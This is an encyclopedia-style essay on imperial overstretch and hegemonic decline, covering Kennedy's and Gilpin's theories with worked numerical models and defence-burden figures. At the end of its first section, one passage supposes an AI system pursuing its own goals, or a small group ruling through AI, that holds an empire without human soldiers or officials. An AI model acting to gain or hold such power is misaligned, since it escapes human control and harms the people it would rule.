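# Imperial Overstretch and Theories of Hegemonic Decline

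## What imperial overstretch means

Imperial overstretch occurs when a state's commitments exceed what its economy can sustain, so that meeting them weakens the economy further. These commitments may include garrisoning provinces, defending allies, patrolling sea lanes or finishing wars. Scholars use the idea mainly to explain why dominant powers such as Habsburg Spain and the British Empire lost their position. It came into general use through historian Paul Kennedy's 1987 book on the great powers since 1500.

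Kennedy (1988) gave the argument in one long paragraph of the introduction to *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*. Near the end of the book, in a section titled *The United States*, he applied it to the leading power of his day. The argument has five steps, some arithmetic and others claims about cause.

1. Economies grow at different speeds, because new technology and new forms of organisation favour some societies over others. Sooner or later the leading state's share of world output falls. If rivals grow faster, the falling share is plain arithmetic. That they will grow faster is an empirical claim about how technology spreads.
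2. Military power rests on productive power and follows it with a delay. This is a claim about cause. Kennedy's main evidence is the outcome of the great coalition wars, which in his reading the side with more material resources always won.
3. Commitments outlast the economic lead that made them affordable. This is a claim about politics. Each commitment had a plausible reason when the state took it on, and dropping any of them looks risky.
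4. A state with a smaller share of world output and the same commitments must spend more of its income on them. This looks like arithmetic, but it needs an extra premise, which the worked example below brings out.
5. The extra money comes out of investment, growth slows, and the share falls faster. A government cannot spend the same pound on a warship and a factory, and that much is accounting. That it would otherwise have gone into the factory, and that growth suffers for the lack of it, are causal claims.

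Kennedy qualified the later steps. He wrote that putting too large a proportion of resources into military purposes is "likely" to weaken a state over the longer term, and that a state that overextends itself "runs the risk" that expansion will cost more than it brings in. He also did not think that less military spending was always better. Porter, writing in War on the Rocks (2015), reads the thesis as being about the balance between economic and military strength. He cites nineteenth-century China, which had a large economy that it could not protect, and the Soviet Union, which had too many arms and a stagnating economy.

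Walt Rostow, an economist who had served as Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser, was an early critic of the claim that military spending slows growth. In *Beware of Historians Bearing False Analogies*, Rostow (1988) pointed out that Taiwan and South Korea grew fast while spending heavily on their militaries, and that Britain's economy kept deteriorating while the country cut the share of income it spent on defence in the years up to 1978. A few cases cannot settle the matter, since poor countries that are catching up may grow fast whatever they spend on arms, but they do show that the claim needs its own evidence.

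### The terms, and a worked example

An empire rules other peoples or territories directly or through dependent governments. A hegemon is strong enough to set the main rules among other states without ruling them directly. The difference affects cost. Hegemonic stability theory, as summarised by NDU Press (2020), the publishing arm of the US National Defense University, holds that a dominant state sets rules that suit it, and that these rules make the system cheaper to police. In practice, the two kinds of power overlap. In *Lesson from five centuries of history* (1988), a review of Kennedy's book for The Christian Science Monitor, Leonard Bushkoff described the American position as an informal empire of bases, treaties and client states. Kennedy's phrase "imperial overstretch" applies to hegemons as well as empires.

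Protection costs are what a dominant power spends on forces, allies and order to keep its position. The term comes from the political scientist Robert Gilpin, who expected a hegemon's protection costs to rise over time. The most easily measured part is the defence burden, military spending as a share of national income. By Rostow's figures, the American burden was 13.2 percent of gross national product at the peak of the Korean War, 8.9 percent in 1967 and 6.5 percent at the end of 1987.

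Relative decline is a fall in a state's share of total power or output, which can happen even while its own output grows. Absolute decline is a fall in the state's own output or military strength. A state can go through a long relative decline without any absolute decline.

In a 1989 essay for The New York Review of Books, Kennedy put American output at $4.8 trillion and Japanese output at about $3.25 trillion, with Japan growing 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points faster each year. Suppose countries A and B start at those sizes, and A grows by 2.5 percent a year and B by 4.5 percent. At the start, A spends 6.5 percent of its output on defence and B spends 3 percent, so A outspends B by 3.2 to 1. The growth rates and defence shares of A and B are assumptions made for the example.

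| | Start | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of A ($ trillion) | 4.80 | 6.14 | 7.87 |
| Output of B ($ trillion) | 3.25 | 5.05 | 7.84 |
| A's share of the combined output | 59.6% | 54.9% | 50.1% |
| A's defence burden if its commitments cost a fixed sum | 6.5% | 5.1% | 4.0% |
| A's defence burden if it keeps outspending B by 3.2 to 1 | 6.5% | 7.9% | 9.6% |

A's economy grows every year, and its output rises by almost two thirds, but B still overtakes it early in year 21. Britain around 1900 was in a similar position, as Kennedy described it in the same essay. It was richer than it had been four decades earlier, with plenty of visible wealth, but it was losing ground in one industry after another to countries that saved and invested more. A growth gap may not last, however. Kennedy (2023), in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers redux*, recalled that Japan's long expansion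 had stopped by 1991.

The two bottom rows show the premise hidden in the fourth step. If A's commitments cost a fixed sum, growth makes them lighter every year, and relative decline does A's budget no harm. The burden rises only if A measures its needs against B. In that case

$$d_A = k \cdot d_B \cdot \frac{Y_B}{Y_A}$$

where $d$ is each country's defence burden, $Y$ its output, and $k$ the ratio of spending that A wants to keep. With $k$ and $d_B$ constant, A's burden grows as fast as B's output gains on A's, which here is about 2 percent a year.

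Rostow saw this problem, though he put it in diplomatic terms. Kennedy knew that the American defence burden had been falling, but answered that other countries had meanwhile grown stronger. Rostow replied that their strength mattered only if the United States sought hegemony over them, and that most of the countries catching up were allies or shared its interest in a balance of power. His reply seems correct but incomplete. A richer ally may lower the leader's costs if it takes over some of the work. Relative decline therefore leads to overstretch only when the states that gain are rivals, or when the leader insists on staying ahead of its allies too.

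### Where the phrase came from

"Overstretch" was first a term in military strategy. Basil Liddell Hart, a British military writer who had seen the losses of the First World War, wanted a less destructive way of fighting. Engelsberg Ideas' *Basil Liddell Hart and the Art of Peace* quotes his objective as "to produce the enemy's increasing overstretch, physical and moral", so he meant something a commander does to an opponent. In 1976, Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of British Naval Mastery* quoted Liddell Hart's phrase "strategical overstretch" and applied it to the British Empire. By 1987 the term had become "imperial overstretch", meaning harm that a leading power does to itself by keeping old promises. The radio programme Fresh Air, in *Paul M. Kennedy*, credited Kennedy's 1987 book with bringing the term into political vocabulary.

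Kennedy defined imperial overstretch more loosely than most people now do. He wrote that the United States' interests and obligations were "far larger than the country's power to defend them all simultaneously". Nearly every great power would meet that description in nearly every year. In a 1988 review of the book for The New York Review of Books, James Joll quoted the British chiefs of staff, who around 1938 could foresee no time when they could hold off Germany, Italy and Japan at once. Kennedy conceded that the United States would hardly have to defend everything at the same time and without allies. The gap between obligations and forces becomes a theory of decline only when combined with the claim that carrying the obligations damages the economy.

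The idea is old. Michael Cox (2023), in *For over 30 years, Paul Kennedy's The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers…*, reports that Kennedy "felt no great ownership" of the thought that all empires lose their coherence over time, and finds overstretch implicit in Thucydides' explanation of the fall of Athens. Kennedy's model was an 1833 essay by the German historian Leopold Ranke, who traced the rise and fall of the European powers but gave much of the credit to moral and spiritual forces. Kennedy's economic emphasis has other precedents. He quoted Lenin, who argued in 1918 that the relative strength of the imperialist powers could not conceivably stay the same for ten or twenty years. In 1943 the American journalist Walter Lippmann offered the same test as Kennedy's in the form of advice, calling for a balance between "the nation's commitments and the nation's power".

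Joll thought the book's general approach added little to Friedrich Engels's remark that nothing depends on economic conditions more than the army and navy. He valued its detail, which brought five centuries of output, revenue, troops and ships into one narrative. That is a fair account of what was new, and it means the thesis depends on how well the individual cases support it.

### Three claims that often travel together

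Both sympathetic and critical readers of Kennedy have tended to treat three separate claims as one: that leading powers decline, that their own overspending causes the decline, and that they cannot avoid it.

The safest of these claims is that leading powers decline, provided the decline is relative. A leader has many rivals, and over a century or two at least one will probably outgrow it. Sometimes the choice of starting date nearly guarantees the result. Law & Liberty's *America's Obvious Decline in Power* makes this point about the United States, whose share of world power could be expected to fall from its level in the early 1950s, when Europe and Japan had yet to recover from the war. Steven Hayward, in Reason's *Past Our Prime?* (1988), noted that the United States was stronger in absolute terms than it had been forty years before.

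Showing that overspending is the cause of decline is much harder. Rostow argued that Kennedy had confused two different processes. In the first, the Habsburgs, Napoleon and Hitler tried to dominate their neighbours, met growing national resistance, and spent more and more to overcome it until they exceeded their means. In the second, Britain lost ground in Europe mainly because other countries learned to industrialise, which a smaller British army would not have prevented.

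In Kennedy's introduction, uneven growth comes first, and overextension becomes "acute" when a state has already begun to decline. Shorter accounts tended to leave out uneven growth. *Officials Upset by Book Saying U.S. Is Courting Decline* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) summarised the thesis as saying that nations decline because military power abroad grows so expensive that it weakens their economies. On that summary, a leading state that limited its military spending could keep its position indefinitely, whereas in Kennedy's account it would still lose ground, only more slowly.

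The two versions also call for different evidence. Kennedy reported "a very significant correlation" over the long term between military strength and productive and revenue-raising capacity. This correlation supports the view that wealth underlies power, but it does not show that military spending destroyed the wealth. To show that, one would need some reason to think that the state would have grown faster if it had spent less on its military.

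Kennedy's readers have disagreed about whether he thought decline was avoidable. Bushkoff found in the book a "mechanistic, almost deterministic world" in which policymaking hardly counts. Cox maintains that Kennedy was no determinist, and Joll that he was not looking for laws that would let him predict the future. Kennedy's own statements seem to conflict. In the 1989 essay he repeated that it was inconceivable for a country as large as the United States to shrink to the obscurity of Spain or the Netherlands. In his 2023 retrospect he held that no nation could expect to remain number one for ever. The two statements are compatible if a leading power is certain to lose first place eventually, but when it does, how far it falls and how much damage is done on the way depend on policy. This claim is hard to refute, because any country still in first place may simply not have fallen yet.

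All of this concerns states that exercise power through people. Soldiers and officials need wages, and they produce little else while they guard and govern. Kennedy observed that a country with extensive overseas obligations will always find it harder to man its forces than one that keeps them at home. An AI actor, meaning an AI system or group of systems that pursues its own goals, or a small human group that rules mainly through AI, might do without most of those people. A rival that grew faster would still gain on it. It would also have expenses other than wages. By Kennedy's account, American spending on new aircraft rose by more than three quarters between Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's first term, while the number of planes bought rose by only 9 percent. How many of the costs that wore down earlier powers would remain for an actor that had replaced its soldiers and officials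 with AI?

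## Why each further conquest costs more

Kennedy's argument starts with a power that already has more commitments than it can comfortably carry. Six years earlier, Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) had proposed an explanation of why states take on so much and why they stop where they do. His third assumption is that a state keeps expanding until the marginal cost of further change (the cost of one more province, for example) equals or exceeds the marginal benefit. Gilpin counted gains in political influence and control of markets as expansion, along with gains in territory, so the rule applies to hegemons as well as empires.

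Economists apply the same rule to a firm, which raises output as long as the next item brings in more than it costs to make. Gilpin thought the comparison suited older empires well. Before modern industry, farmland and the people who worked it produced most wealth, so a ruler who wanted more revenue usually had to take more land.

Expansion at first makes further expansion easier. New territory supplies taxes and recruits, and the cost per unit of territory falls because of economies of scale. If this went on for ever, Gilpin pointed out, one state would end up ruling everyone. He therefore described the costs of expansion as a U-shaped curve, falling and then rising, and the growth of a state over time as an S-shaped one. The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic equation

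$$\frac{dA}{dt} = rA\left(1 - \frac{A}{K}\right)$$

where $A$ is the state's territory, $r$ its early rate of growth and $K$ the size at which it stops. Gilpin cites Hornell Hart, who fitted this curve to the territorial growth of ancient and modern empires. The fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Almost anything that grows and then stops traces a rough S, and historians can read $K$ off the map only after the expansion has ended. A good fit does not reveal whether rising costs stopped the empire or a lost battle did.

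### An empire of provinces

Suppose that each province yields 10 a year and that the nth province costs 2 + n to hold, so the first costs 3, the second 4 and so on. To keep things simple, this leaves out the early stage in which costs fall. The yearly surplus from n provinces is

$$\text{surplus} = 10n - \sum_{i=1}^{n}(2+i) = 8n - \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

| Provinces | Cost of the last one | Total cost | Surplus if each yields 10 | Surplus if each yields 8 |
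|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 18 | 22 | 14 |
| 6 | 8 | 33 | 27 | 15 |
| 8 | 10 | 52 | 28 | 12 |
| 12 | 14 | 102 | 18 | −6 |
| 15 | 17 | 150 | 0 | −30 |

Expansion should stop at eight provinces, where the eighth costs exactly as much as it yields and the surplus is 28. The surplus falls to 18 at twelve provinces and to zero at fifteen.

Between eight and fifteen provinces, the empire is too large but still solvent, and its rulers could easily miss the problem. With twelve provinces, the average cost is 8.5 and the average yield is 10, so the empire makes an overall profit even though the twelfth province loses 4 every year. Overstretch in the strict sense begins only after the fifteenth province, when the home economy has to cover a deficit. Gilpin's third assumption thus explains where expansion ought to stop, but a state that expands past that point may stay rich for some time.

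If yields fall to 8, the best size falls to six provinces. The seventh and eighth provinces, which cost 9 and 10, now together lose 3 a year, although the empire has neither conquered anything nor lost a battle. Costs that rise after expansion has ended have the same effect.

The rule also assumes that whoever decides on a conquest both collects the yield and pays the cost. A commander who keeps the plunder while the treasury pays for the garrison has good reason to keep conquering past the eighth province. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter, in a passage quoted by the blog Practical Eschatology (2014), counted looting among the reasons Rome's expansion was so successful at first. But plunder comes only once, and a government that mistook the first year's loot for a permanent yield would conquer too much even if it followed Gilpin's rule exactly.

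### Distance, terrain and rivals

Why should the next province cost more than the last? The simplest answer is that it is usually further away. The economist Kenneth Boulding called the effect the loss-of-strength gradient in a book of 1962, and Pickering (2012), in *Proximity, maps and conflict*, quotes his four-word summary, "the further, the weaker". In its simplest form,

$$S(d) = S_0 - g\,d$$

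where $S_0$ is a state's strength at home, $d$ the distance from home and $g$ the strength it loses per unit of distance.

Suppose two states are 1,000 miles apart, with strengths of 100 and 60 at home, and each loses 5 points per 100 miles from home. The stronger state would reach the weaker one's capital with a strength of 50, too little to take it. Both would have a strength of 55 at a point 900 miles from the stronger state's capital, and a frontier might settle there. If better roads cut the loss to 3 points per 100 miles, the stronger state would arrive with 70 and could conquer its neighbour outright.

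Gilpin used the gradient to explain why so many early empires grew up along rivers or around the Mediterranean, where transport was cheap. He argued that the Mongols and Arabs could build huge empires on land because open steppe and desert served people who had mastered the horse much as the sea served sailors.

The statistical evidence is less direct. Pickering compiled ten measures of the distance between states and tested them against wars from 1946 to 2001. His data contained 553,274 yearly observations of pairs of states, of which 294 were years of war. He concluded that distance remains an important variable. But his data cover where states fight, not what it costs them to hold land, and neighbours may fight more often because they have more to quarrel about. Boulding himself lost confidence that strength, the other half of the formula, could be measured. In 1962 he thought a numerical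 measure difficult but possible, and by 1989 he considered it "virtually impossible".

*The Supply Side Determinants of Territory and Conflict* comes closer to testing the mechanism, using a laboratory experiment and a model that combines Boulding's gradient with economies of scale in the production of violence. It reports that higher fixed costs of entering a conflict made exclusive territories more likely, and that median behaviour stayed close to the model's predictions. This is some reason to think that people respond to such costs when they can see them, though rulers often could not.

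Schelling (1963) raised this problem of uncertainty in *War Without Pain, and Other Models*, a review of Boulding's book. He recalled Clausewitz's warning that an offensive that loses momentum in enemy territory ends in a reversal rather than a stable frontier. In the example, a state may learn what it takes to conquer the ninth province only by invading it, and by then it may be in danger of losing the eighth.

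Terrain also explains less than one might expect. Marginal Revolution's *What would count as an explanation of the size of China?* (2017) lists cases that any theory should account for, including mountainous Tibet, which became a fairly coherent state early on, and Yunnan, which joined China late but stayed. Korea remained separate despite its land border with China. Distance and mountains alone would not have predicted all three outcomes.

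Other states also limit expansion. Gilpin cites a list of the Roman Empire's boundaries that includes peoples as well as terrain: the desert to the south, the sea to the west, the forest and the Germans to the north, and the Parthians to the east. In his account, an expanding state at first has open space around it. Later it runs into other expanding states, which may form coalitions against it, and the cost of further conquest rises sharply. His own history only partly supports this mechanism. He credits balancing coalitions with preserving the independence of the European states, but he also writes that a universal empire had unified every earlier system, which would mean that coalitions usually failed.

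### The cost of governing

An empire has to govern the neighbours it conquers. In *The Pattern of the Chinese Past*, Elvin (1973) asked why the Chinese Empire held together when the other empires of antiquity and the Middle Ages collapsed. According to Gilpin, part of Elvin's answer was that an empire's costs tend to grow geometrically with its size, while its resources grow only arithmetically. A larger empire needs a larger army on its borders and a larger bureaucracy within them.

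Taken literally, this claim is much harsher than the province example. If resources start at 10 and rise by 10 with each step of expansion, while costs start at 1 and double each time, the surplus peaks at 34 on the fifth step and becomes a deficit of 48 by the eighth. Such an empire would have very little warning. Gilpin gives no counts of soldiers or officials to show that costs behaved this way, and "geometrically" may be best read as "faster than resources".

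Elvin thought that a large state could survive if it stayed far enough ahead of its neighbours in technology and organisation. Frederic Wakeman accepted this for the Han dynasty but not for the period after the fourth century, when China and the West diverged. He objected that Elvin had dismissed the Chinese ideal of unity as a force of its own. *Political Institution and Long Run Economic Trajectory* (Ma, 2012) poses a more direct difficulty for the idea that costs rise with size. Using an index of political unification and a record of warfare over two millennia, Ma argues that the empire's large size, together with monopoly rule and a long time horizon, could lead to low taxes and stable dynasties. If the cost of ruling each subject had risen steeply with size, we would expect heavy taxes.

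Tainter's broader theory, published in a 1988 book, is that societies solve problems by adding offices, rules and specialists, and that each addition eventually brings less benefit per unit of cost. His chapter *Understanding collapse* gives six reasons why this happens in government: bureaucracies grow, they become more specialised, old solutions stay in place when new ones arrive, taxes rise, and rulers spend more on legitimacy and on internal control and external defence. Returns also fall because societies try cheap arrangements first, such as part-time leaders, and turn to full-time leaders later.

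A version of the argument published by the Schumacher Center for a New Economics cites information processing as evidence, because spending on it brings diminishing returns in many fields. One reason may be that the number of pairs who must consult each other grows faster than the number of officials. Ten officials who must all consult one another form 45 pairs, while twenty form 190. A hierarchy reduces the number of conversations but adds supervisors' salaries.

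Tainter thought that falling returns shrink a society's reserves, so that a shock it would once have absorbed becomes more and more likely to destroy it. He did not think that falling returns bring a society down by themselves. According to Practical Eschatology, he also conceded that nobody can calculate the marginal return, which is a serious gap because the whole theory concerns how that return changes. Gilpin adds that Boulding, Anthony Downs and Karl Wittfogel each described a similar law of diminishing returns to administration or control. Their agreement makes the idea more plausible but does not provide the missing measurements.

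### Regions that leave and societies that change

Even a well-run empire may contain regions that would do better alone. Gilpin adopts the economist Trout Rader's condition for stability, that no combination of regions could break away and get a higher return than it gets inside the empire. Suppose a region pays 10 in tax, receives protection and trade worth 7, and could provide the same for itself at a cost of 8. It would gain 2 by leaving, if the centre could not force it back.

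Distance helps such a region. Anderton and Carter (2012) explain in *Geography and Technology of Conflict* that a home base in Boulding's model can be a rebel hideout in the jungle or the mountains as well as a capital. The rebels fight near home at full strength against an imperial army that arrives weakened. Prosperity may help them too, because trade concentrates wealth in particular places, which then have more to gain from keeping their own revenue.

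Gilpin's evidence here is mostly what rulers did to prevent secession. The Chinese Empire kept its cities as administrative centres and discouraged commercial ones that might break off. Augustus gave colonial elites Roman citizenship and with it a stake in the empire. Such policies seem to have worked for long periods, but they either kept commerce from developing or required the centre to share benefits.

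The last of Gilpin's limits is change within the conquering society. Wealth makes people less willing to fight or take risks, and the interests of individuals diverge from those of the state. He finds versions of the idea in Polybius, Montesquieu and the fourteenth-century historian Ibn Khaldun, who thought that city life and the spoils of conquest corrupted the nomads who built empires. This is probably the weakest of the limits, because the change is hard to date. Polybius foresaw Rome's decay in the second century BC, but Rome kept adding provinces for more than two hundred years.

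### How firm is the limit?

Gilpin himself raised the objection that states of very different sizes exist side by side. Singapore, for example, survives as an independent city-state alongside continental powers. He replied that the typical size of the leading states does change with technology and economic conditions, as when the nation-states of western Europe eclipsed the Italian city-states. One could also reply that each state has its own costs and so its own best size, which is reasonable but makes the theory very hard to refute. If scholars infer a state's costs from the size at which it stopped growing, any size will fit the theory. Gilpin acknowledged this, describing his ideas as a plausible account rather than a set of tested hypotheses. A proper test would need figures for what individual provinces cost and yielded.

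Better transport moves the limit outward. If the nth province costs 2 + n/2 instead of 2 + n, the best size doubles from 8 to 16 and the surplus rises from 28 to 60. However, rivals can adopt the same transport, and new defences can push the limit back in. Gilpin pointed to advances in fortification in the later Middle Ages, which helped preserve the Byzantine Empire and kept feudal Europe divided.

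Geometry creates a problem for Elvin's claim in particular. A round territory of radius $r$ has a border of $2\pi r$ and an area of $\pi r^2$, so doubling the radius gives four times the land but only twice the border. If revenue depends on area, the frontier becomes cheaper to guard relative to revenue. Distance takes back only part of this advantage. Suppose that each mile of border costs $a + br$ to guard, because supplies must travel further. The cost per unit of area is then

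$$\frac{2\pi r(a + br)}{\pi r^2} = \frac{2a}{r} + 2b$$

which falls towards $2b$ as the empire grows and never rises. Unless the neighbours also get stronger, border defence cannot be what makes large empires unprofitable.

If the cost of governing each square mile of the interior is proportional to its distance from the capital, however, total cost grows with $r^3$ and revenue with $r^2$, where $r$ is the empire's radius. Doubling the radius then doubles the cost per unit of revenue. Elvin's argument about the bureaucracy therefore looks much stronger than his argument about the border army. An empire can avoid some of the administrative expense by leaving local elites to govern, but those elites then control the taxes and officials they would need to break away.

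## Why a dominant position becomes more expensive to hold

The empire in the province example could become too large without conquering anything more, if yields fell or costs rose after it stopped expanding. Gilpin's fourth assumption is that this usually happens. Once a state has expanded as far as is profitable, the cost of maintaining the status quo tends to "rise faster than the economic capacity to support the status quo". The result is a fiscal crisis and, if the state cannot resolve it, economic and political decline.

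The chapter *Equilibrium and Decline* (1981) treats armies, payments to allies and foreign aid as a drain on the economy. They may be necessary, but they do not produce the income that pays for them. A state can therefore stay dominant only while it has an economic surplus, meaning income left after paying the costs of production and of rule.

### Protection, consumption and investment

Gilpin divides national income into protection, consumption and investment. Protection covers national security and the security of citizens' property, so it is somewhat wider than military spending. Consumption covers what households buy and what governments spend on non-military services. Investment goes back into land, labour and industrial plant. If protection and consumption both take a larger share, investment's share must fall, unless the state can draw on the resources of other economies. Lower investment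 slows growth, and slower growth makes the same demands harder to meet, so the state cuts investment again.

Suppose that a state has an income of 100, which grows by 2 percent a year. Protection costs 8 and grows by 4 percent a year, while consumption always takes 72 percent of income. The protection share doubles to 16 percent in about 36 years, and the investment share falls from 20 percent to 12. In general,

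$$s_t = s_0\left(\frac{1+g_P}{1+g_Y}\right)^t$$

where $s$ is the protection share, $g_P$ the growth rate of protection costs and $g_Y$ the growth rate of income. The share rises only if protection costs grow faster than income. Showing that an empire's costs rose, even steeply, is therefore not enough. Costs that grow by 4 percent a year become lighter in an economy that grows by 5.

There is no spiral yet, because income grows by 2 percent whatever happens to investment. A spiral appears if the growth rate is instead a tenth of the investment share, so that investing 20 percent of income gives growth of 2 percent and investing 12 percent gives growth of 1.2 percent.

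| | Start | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Growth fixed at 2 percent** | | | | | |
| Income | 100 | 122 | 149 | 181 | 221 |
| Protection share | 8.0% | 9.7% | 11.8% | 14.3% | 17.4% |
| Investment share | 20.0% | 18.3% | 16.2% | 13.7% | 10.6% |
| **Growth depends on investment** | | | | | |
| Income | 100 | 121 | 143 | 165 | 183 |
| Protection share | 8.0% | 9.8% | 12.2% | 15.7% | 21.0% |
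| Investment share | 20.0% | 18.2% | 15.8% | 12.3% | 7.0% |

The protection share now doubles in about 31 years, and investment runs out after about 48 years instead of 65. The feedback lowers income by only about 3 percent after twenty years, but by 17 percent after forty.

The feedback also creates a tipping point. If protection costs and income both grow by 2 percent a year, the shares stay constant. But if a war permanently raises protection from 8 to 10 percent of income, investment falls to 18 percent and growth to 1.8 percent. Protection costs then grow faster than income, even though they still grow by only 2 percent a year.

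This depends heavily on consumption keeping its 72 percent share of income. With growth fixed at 2 percent, income roughly doubles in 36 years. If the whole increase in protection's share came out of consumption, consumption's share would fall to 64 percent, but consumers would still have about 80 percent more than at the start, and investment would keep its 20 percent. The government would only have to persuade people to accept slower gains. Gilpin thinks this is politically very difficult, though he also says that growth reduces the conflict over shares. On his own account, the squeeze should therefore be manageable until growth slows.

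### Changes inside the leading state

Gilpin lists five internal changes that weaken a dominant state: growth slows, weapons become more expensive, consumption rises, the economy shifts towards services, and affluence changes people's values. The evidence is much stronger for some of these changes than for others.

Gilpin explains slowing growth using the economist Harvey Leibenstein's phases of growth in a typical economy. An underdeveloped economy grows slowly or not at all, then grows fast by importing techniques from more advanced economies, and slows again when it is mature and has fewer new techniques to adopt. This explains well why followers gain on a leader. It is less useful for predicting when a leader will slow down, because Gilpin's own exceptions are so large. Imperial China kept innovating for many centuries before it stagnated, and Britain renewed itself several times in three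 hundred years.

The shift to services adds no expense of its own, so it is probably best understood as one cause of slow growth. The economist Colin Clark observed that workers move from farming into manufacturing and then into services, where productivity tends to rise more slowly. Gilpin acknowledges that a service economy can keep growing by investing in knowledge and skills.

The "law of the increasing cost of war" holds that the most efficient military techniques tend to become more expensive. Gilpin thinks Adam Smith may have been the first to notice this. Gilpin uses "law" to mean only a tendency that other developments may counteract. Eloranta and Hoffman's *Cliometric Approaches to War*, a review of quantitative research on the economics of war, reports an estimate that technological advances raised the real cost per soldier by about 5.5 percent a year after the Second World War.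 At that rate the cost doubles every thirteen years.

But states pay for what soldiers can do, and that has changed too. Eloranta and Hoffman add that nuclear and other new weapons drastically increased the "bang for each buck", and that European arms-makers became tremendously more productive in the early modern period. Armies can also shrink. If the cost per soldier rises 5.5 percent a year and the number of soldiers falls 3.5 percent, total spending grows only about 2 percent. The estimate therefore supports the law for the cost of a soldier, but doesn't show that security itself follows it.

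Gilpin also argues that rich societies have to pay more to recruit soldiers, and gives the example of Rome's mercenaries. But if an army employs the same fraction of the population, it takes a larger share of the society's income only when soldiers' pay rises faster than everyone else's income. Gilpin gives no figures to show that soldiers' pay rose that fast.

The main evidence on consumption is Wagner's law, a nineteenth-century German economist's claim that public spending grows faster than the economy. Gilpin reports that later research tends to support it, although the pattern may be cyclical. For older empires he quotes the historian Carlo Cipolla, who used taxes because he had no reliable figures for what governments bought. In Spain the revenue from two taxes rose more than fivefold between 1504 and 1596. Prices more than trebled, so the real increase was much smaller, though other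 revenues grew faster than these two taxes. Because Cipolla counted military spending as public consumption, his evidence shows that states took more, but not that civilian consumption crowded out investment.

Gilpin considers the effects of affluence one of the most important changes, but he is also most cautious about them. Conservatives in declining societies complain that leisure has triumphed over hard work and rights over responsibility. He warns scholars to be wary of "such moralizing", but still thinks the complaint recurs too often to be baseless. That argument needs evidence that moralists in rising societies complain less, which he does not provide.

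Even without moral decay, people who have long been dominant may come to see their position as natural, and so neither make concessions to rivals nor pay to resist them. The historian E. H. Carr accused the British of this in the 1930s. Historians can check such a charge against budgets and diplomatic records. However, a complacent state spends too little on protection, which is the opposite of overstretch.

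### Stronger rivals

The external change is that rivals grow in number or strength, so the leader has to spend more to stay as far ahead. This is what raised country A's defence burden in the earlier example. Gilpin adds that allies tend to leave the leader to pay more than its share, and that the leader's techniques spread to its competitors.

Some of this work may grow simply because there are more states. Harrison and Wolf (2011), in *The Frequency of Wars*, found that the number of pairs of countries in military disputes rose by about 2 percent a year from 1870 to 2001. The number of independent states grew from fewer than 50 to more than 180 over the same period, and there was no upward trend in disputes relative to the number of possible pairs. The United States accounted for 9.3 percent of the total count from 1870 to 1945 and 11.2 percent from 1946 to 1991, so its disputes multiplied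 slightly faster than everyone else's. The count is only a rough guide to cost, because it includes mere displays of force and because one strong rival may be more expensive than many weak ones.

A dominant state also has to pay for bases and campaigns abroad in money that foreigners will accept. According to Gilpin, Britain did this after 1870 with returns on its overseas investments and sales of services, despite a worsening trade balance. The United States relied on its trade surplus and gold reserves until 1959. From 1961 to 1971 it also paid in newly printed dollars, which its allies had to accept under fixed exchange rates, in effect lending it the money. A hegemon can therefore escape the limits of the three-way budget for a while by using other countries' resources, though Gilpin thinks the American method ended in costly inflation.

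### Two historical comparisons

Gilpin's classic case is the Netherlands. In the mid-seventeenth century, the Dutch Republic was the financial and industrial leader of Europe, with technically superior ships and goods that outsold all others. As its enemies multiplied, it raised land taxes to pay for fleets and armies. The taxes pushed up food prices, so workers demanded higher wages, which made Dutch goods less competitive. The Republic lost its high profit margins and fell behind Britain, although it did not decline in absolute terms.

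The sequence is plausible, but it does its damage through wages and prices, whereas the spiral works by squeezing investment. Gilpin also gives no figures that separate the effect of taxes from the effect of better competitors. And England, which overtook the Dutch, was itself spending heavily on war. Eloranta and Hoffman report that defence took 82 percent of the English state budget in 1690 and 88 percent in 1710. These are shares of government spending, not national income, so they cannot show which country carried the heavier burden, but they do show that England rose while war dominated its budget.

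Gilpin quotes the political scientists Harold and Margaret Sprout to show how much more expensive dominance had become. British military spending in the 1860s averaged less than £30 million a year. Adjusted for inflation and exchange rates, this was between 1 and 2 percent of what the United States spent each year in the 1950s and early 1960s. The Sprouts concluded that Britain had nevertheless exerted at least as much influence as the United States.

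The comparison does not account for the size of the two economies. By Eloranta and Hoffman's figures, British military spending averaged 2.6 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) from 1870 to 1913, and American spending averaged 6.7 percent from the Second World War to 1991. As a share of GDP, American spending was thus about two and a half times British spending. These periods do not match the Sprouts' exactly, but no plausible adjustment would raise the ratio to fifty.

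Britain's burden may also have been too low to serve as a standard. It was below the great-power average of 3.1 percent, and Eloranta (2007), in *From the great illusion to the Great War*, finds that British and American restraint encouraged other states to spend more. In any case, the comparison is between two leaders facing different rivals. The fourth assumption is about what happens to one leader as its dominance ages, so testing it requires following the same state over time.

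### Defence burdens since 1870

Gilpin conceded that the cost of war now tends less to outgrow national income, and that protection takes a smaller share of income than it used to. He attributed this to more effective weapons and to the security that Britain and then the United States provided for most other states. He thought the two leaders had themselves also paid less than the historical norm. In a footnote, he suggested that protection may have become cheaper because modern weapons are so destructive.

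The later figures support the concession. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) publishes estimates up to 2025, and Our World in Data's *Long-run trends in military spending and personnel* gives a world figure for 1960. The two series use different methods, so small differences between them mean little.

| | Defence burden (percent of GDP) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, average 1870–1913 | 2.6 | Eloranta and Hoffman |
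| United States, average 1870–1913 | 0.7 | Eloranta and Hoffman |
| United States, 1952–54 | above 10 | Eloranta and Hoffman |
| United States, post-war average to 1991 | 6.7 | Eloranta and Hoffman |
| United States, 2016 and 2025 | 3.4 and 3.1 | SIPRI |
| China, 2016 and 2025 | 1.7 and 1.7 | SIPRI |
| Russia, 2016 and 2025 | 5.4 and 7.5 | SIPRI |
| World, 1960 | 6 | Our World in Data |
| World, 2016 and 2025 | 2.2 and 2.5 | SIPRI |

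The American military burden fell by more than two thirds between the early 1950s and 2025, yet the United States is still the world's largest military spender. This means its military spending grew at least 1.6 percentage points a year more slowly than its economy. Starting in the early 1950s exaggerates the decline because the Korean War had raised spending, but starting from Rostow's 6.5 percent for 1987 gives a similar gap of about 1.9 points. For the world as a whole, Our World in Data finds no clear downward trend in military spending per head, but incomes grew faster than spending.

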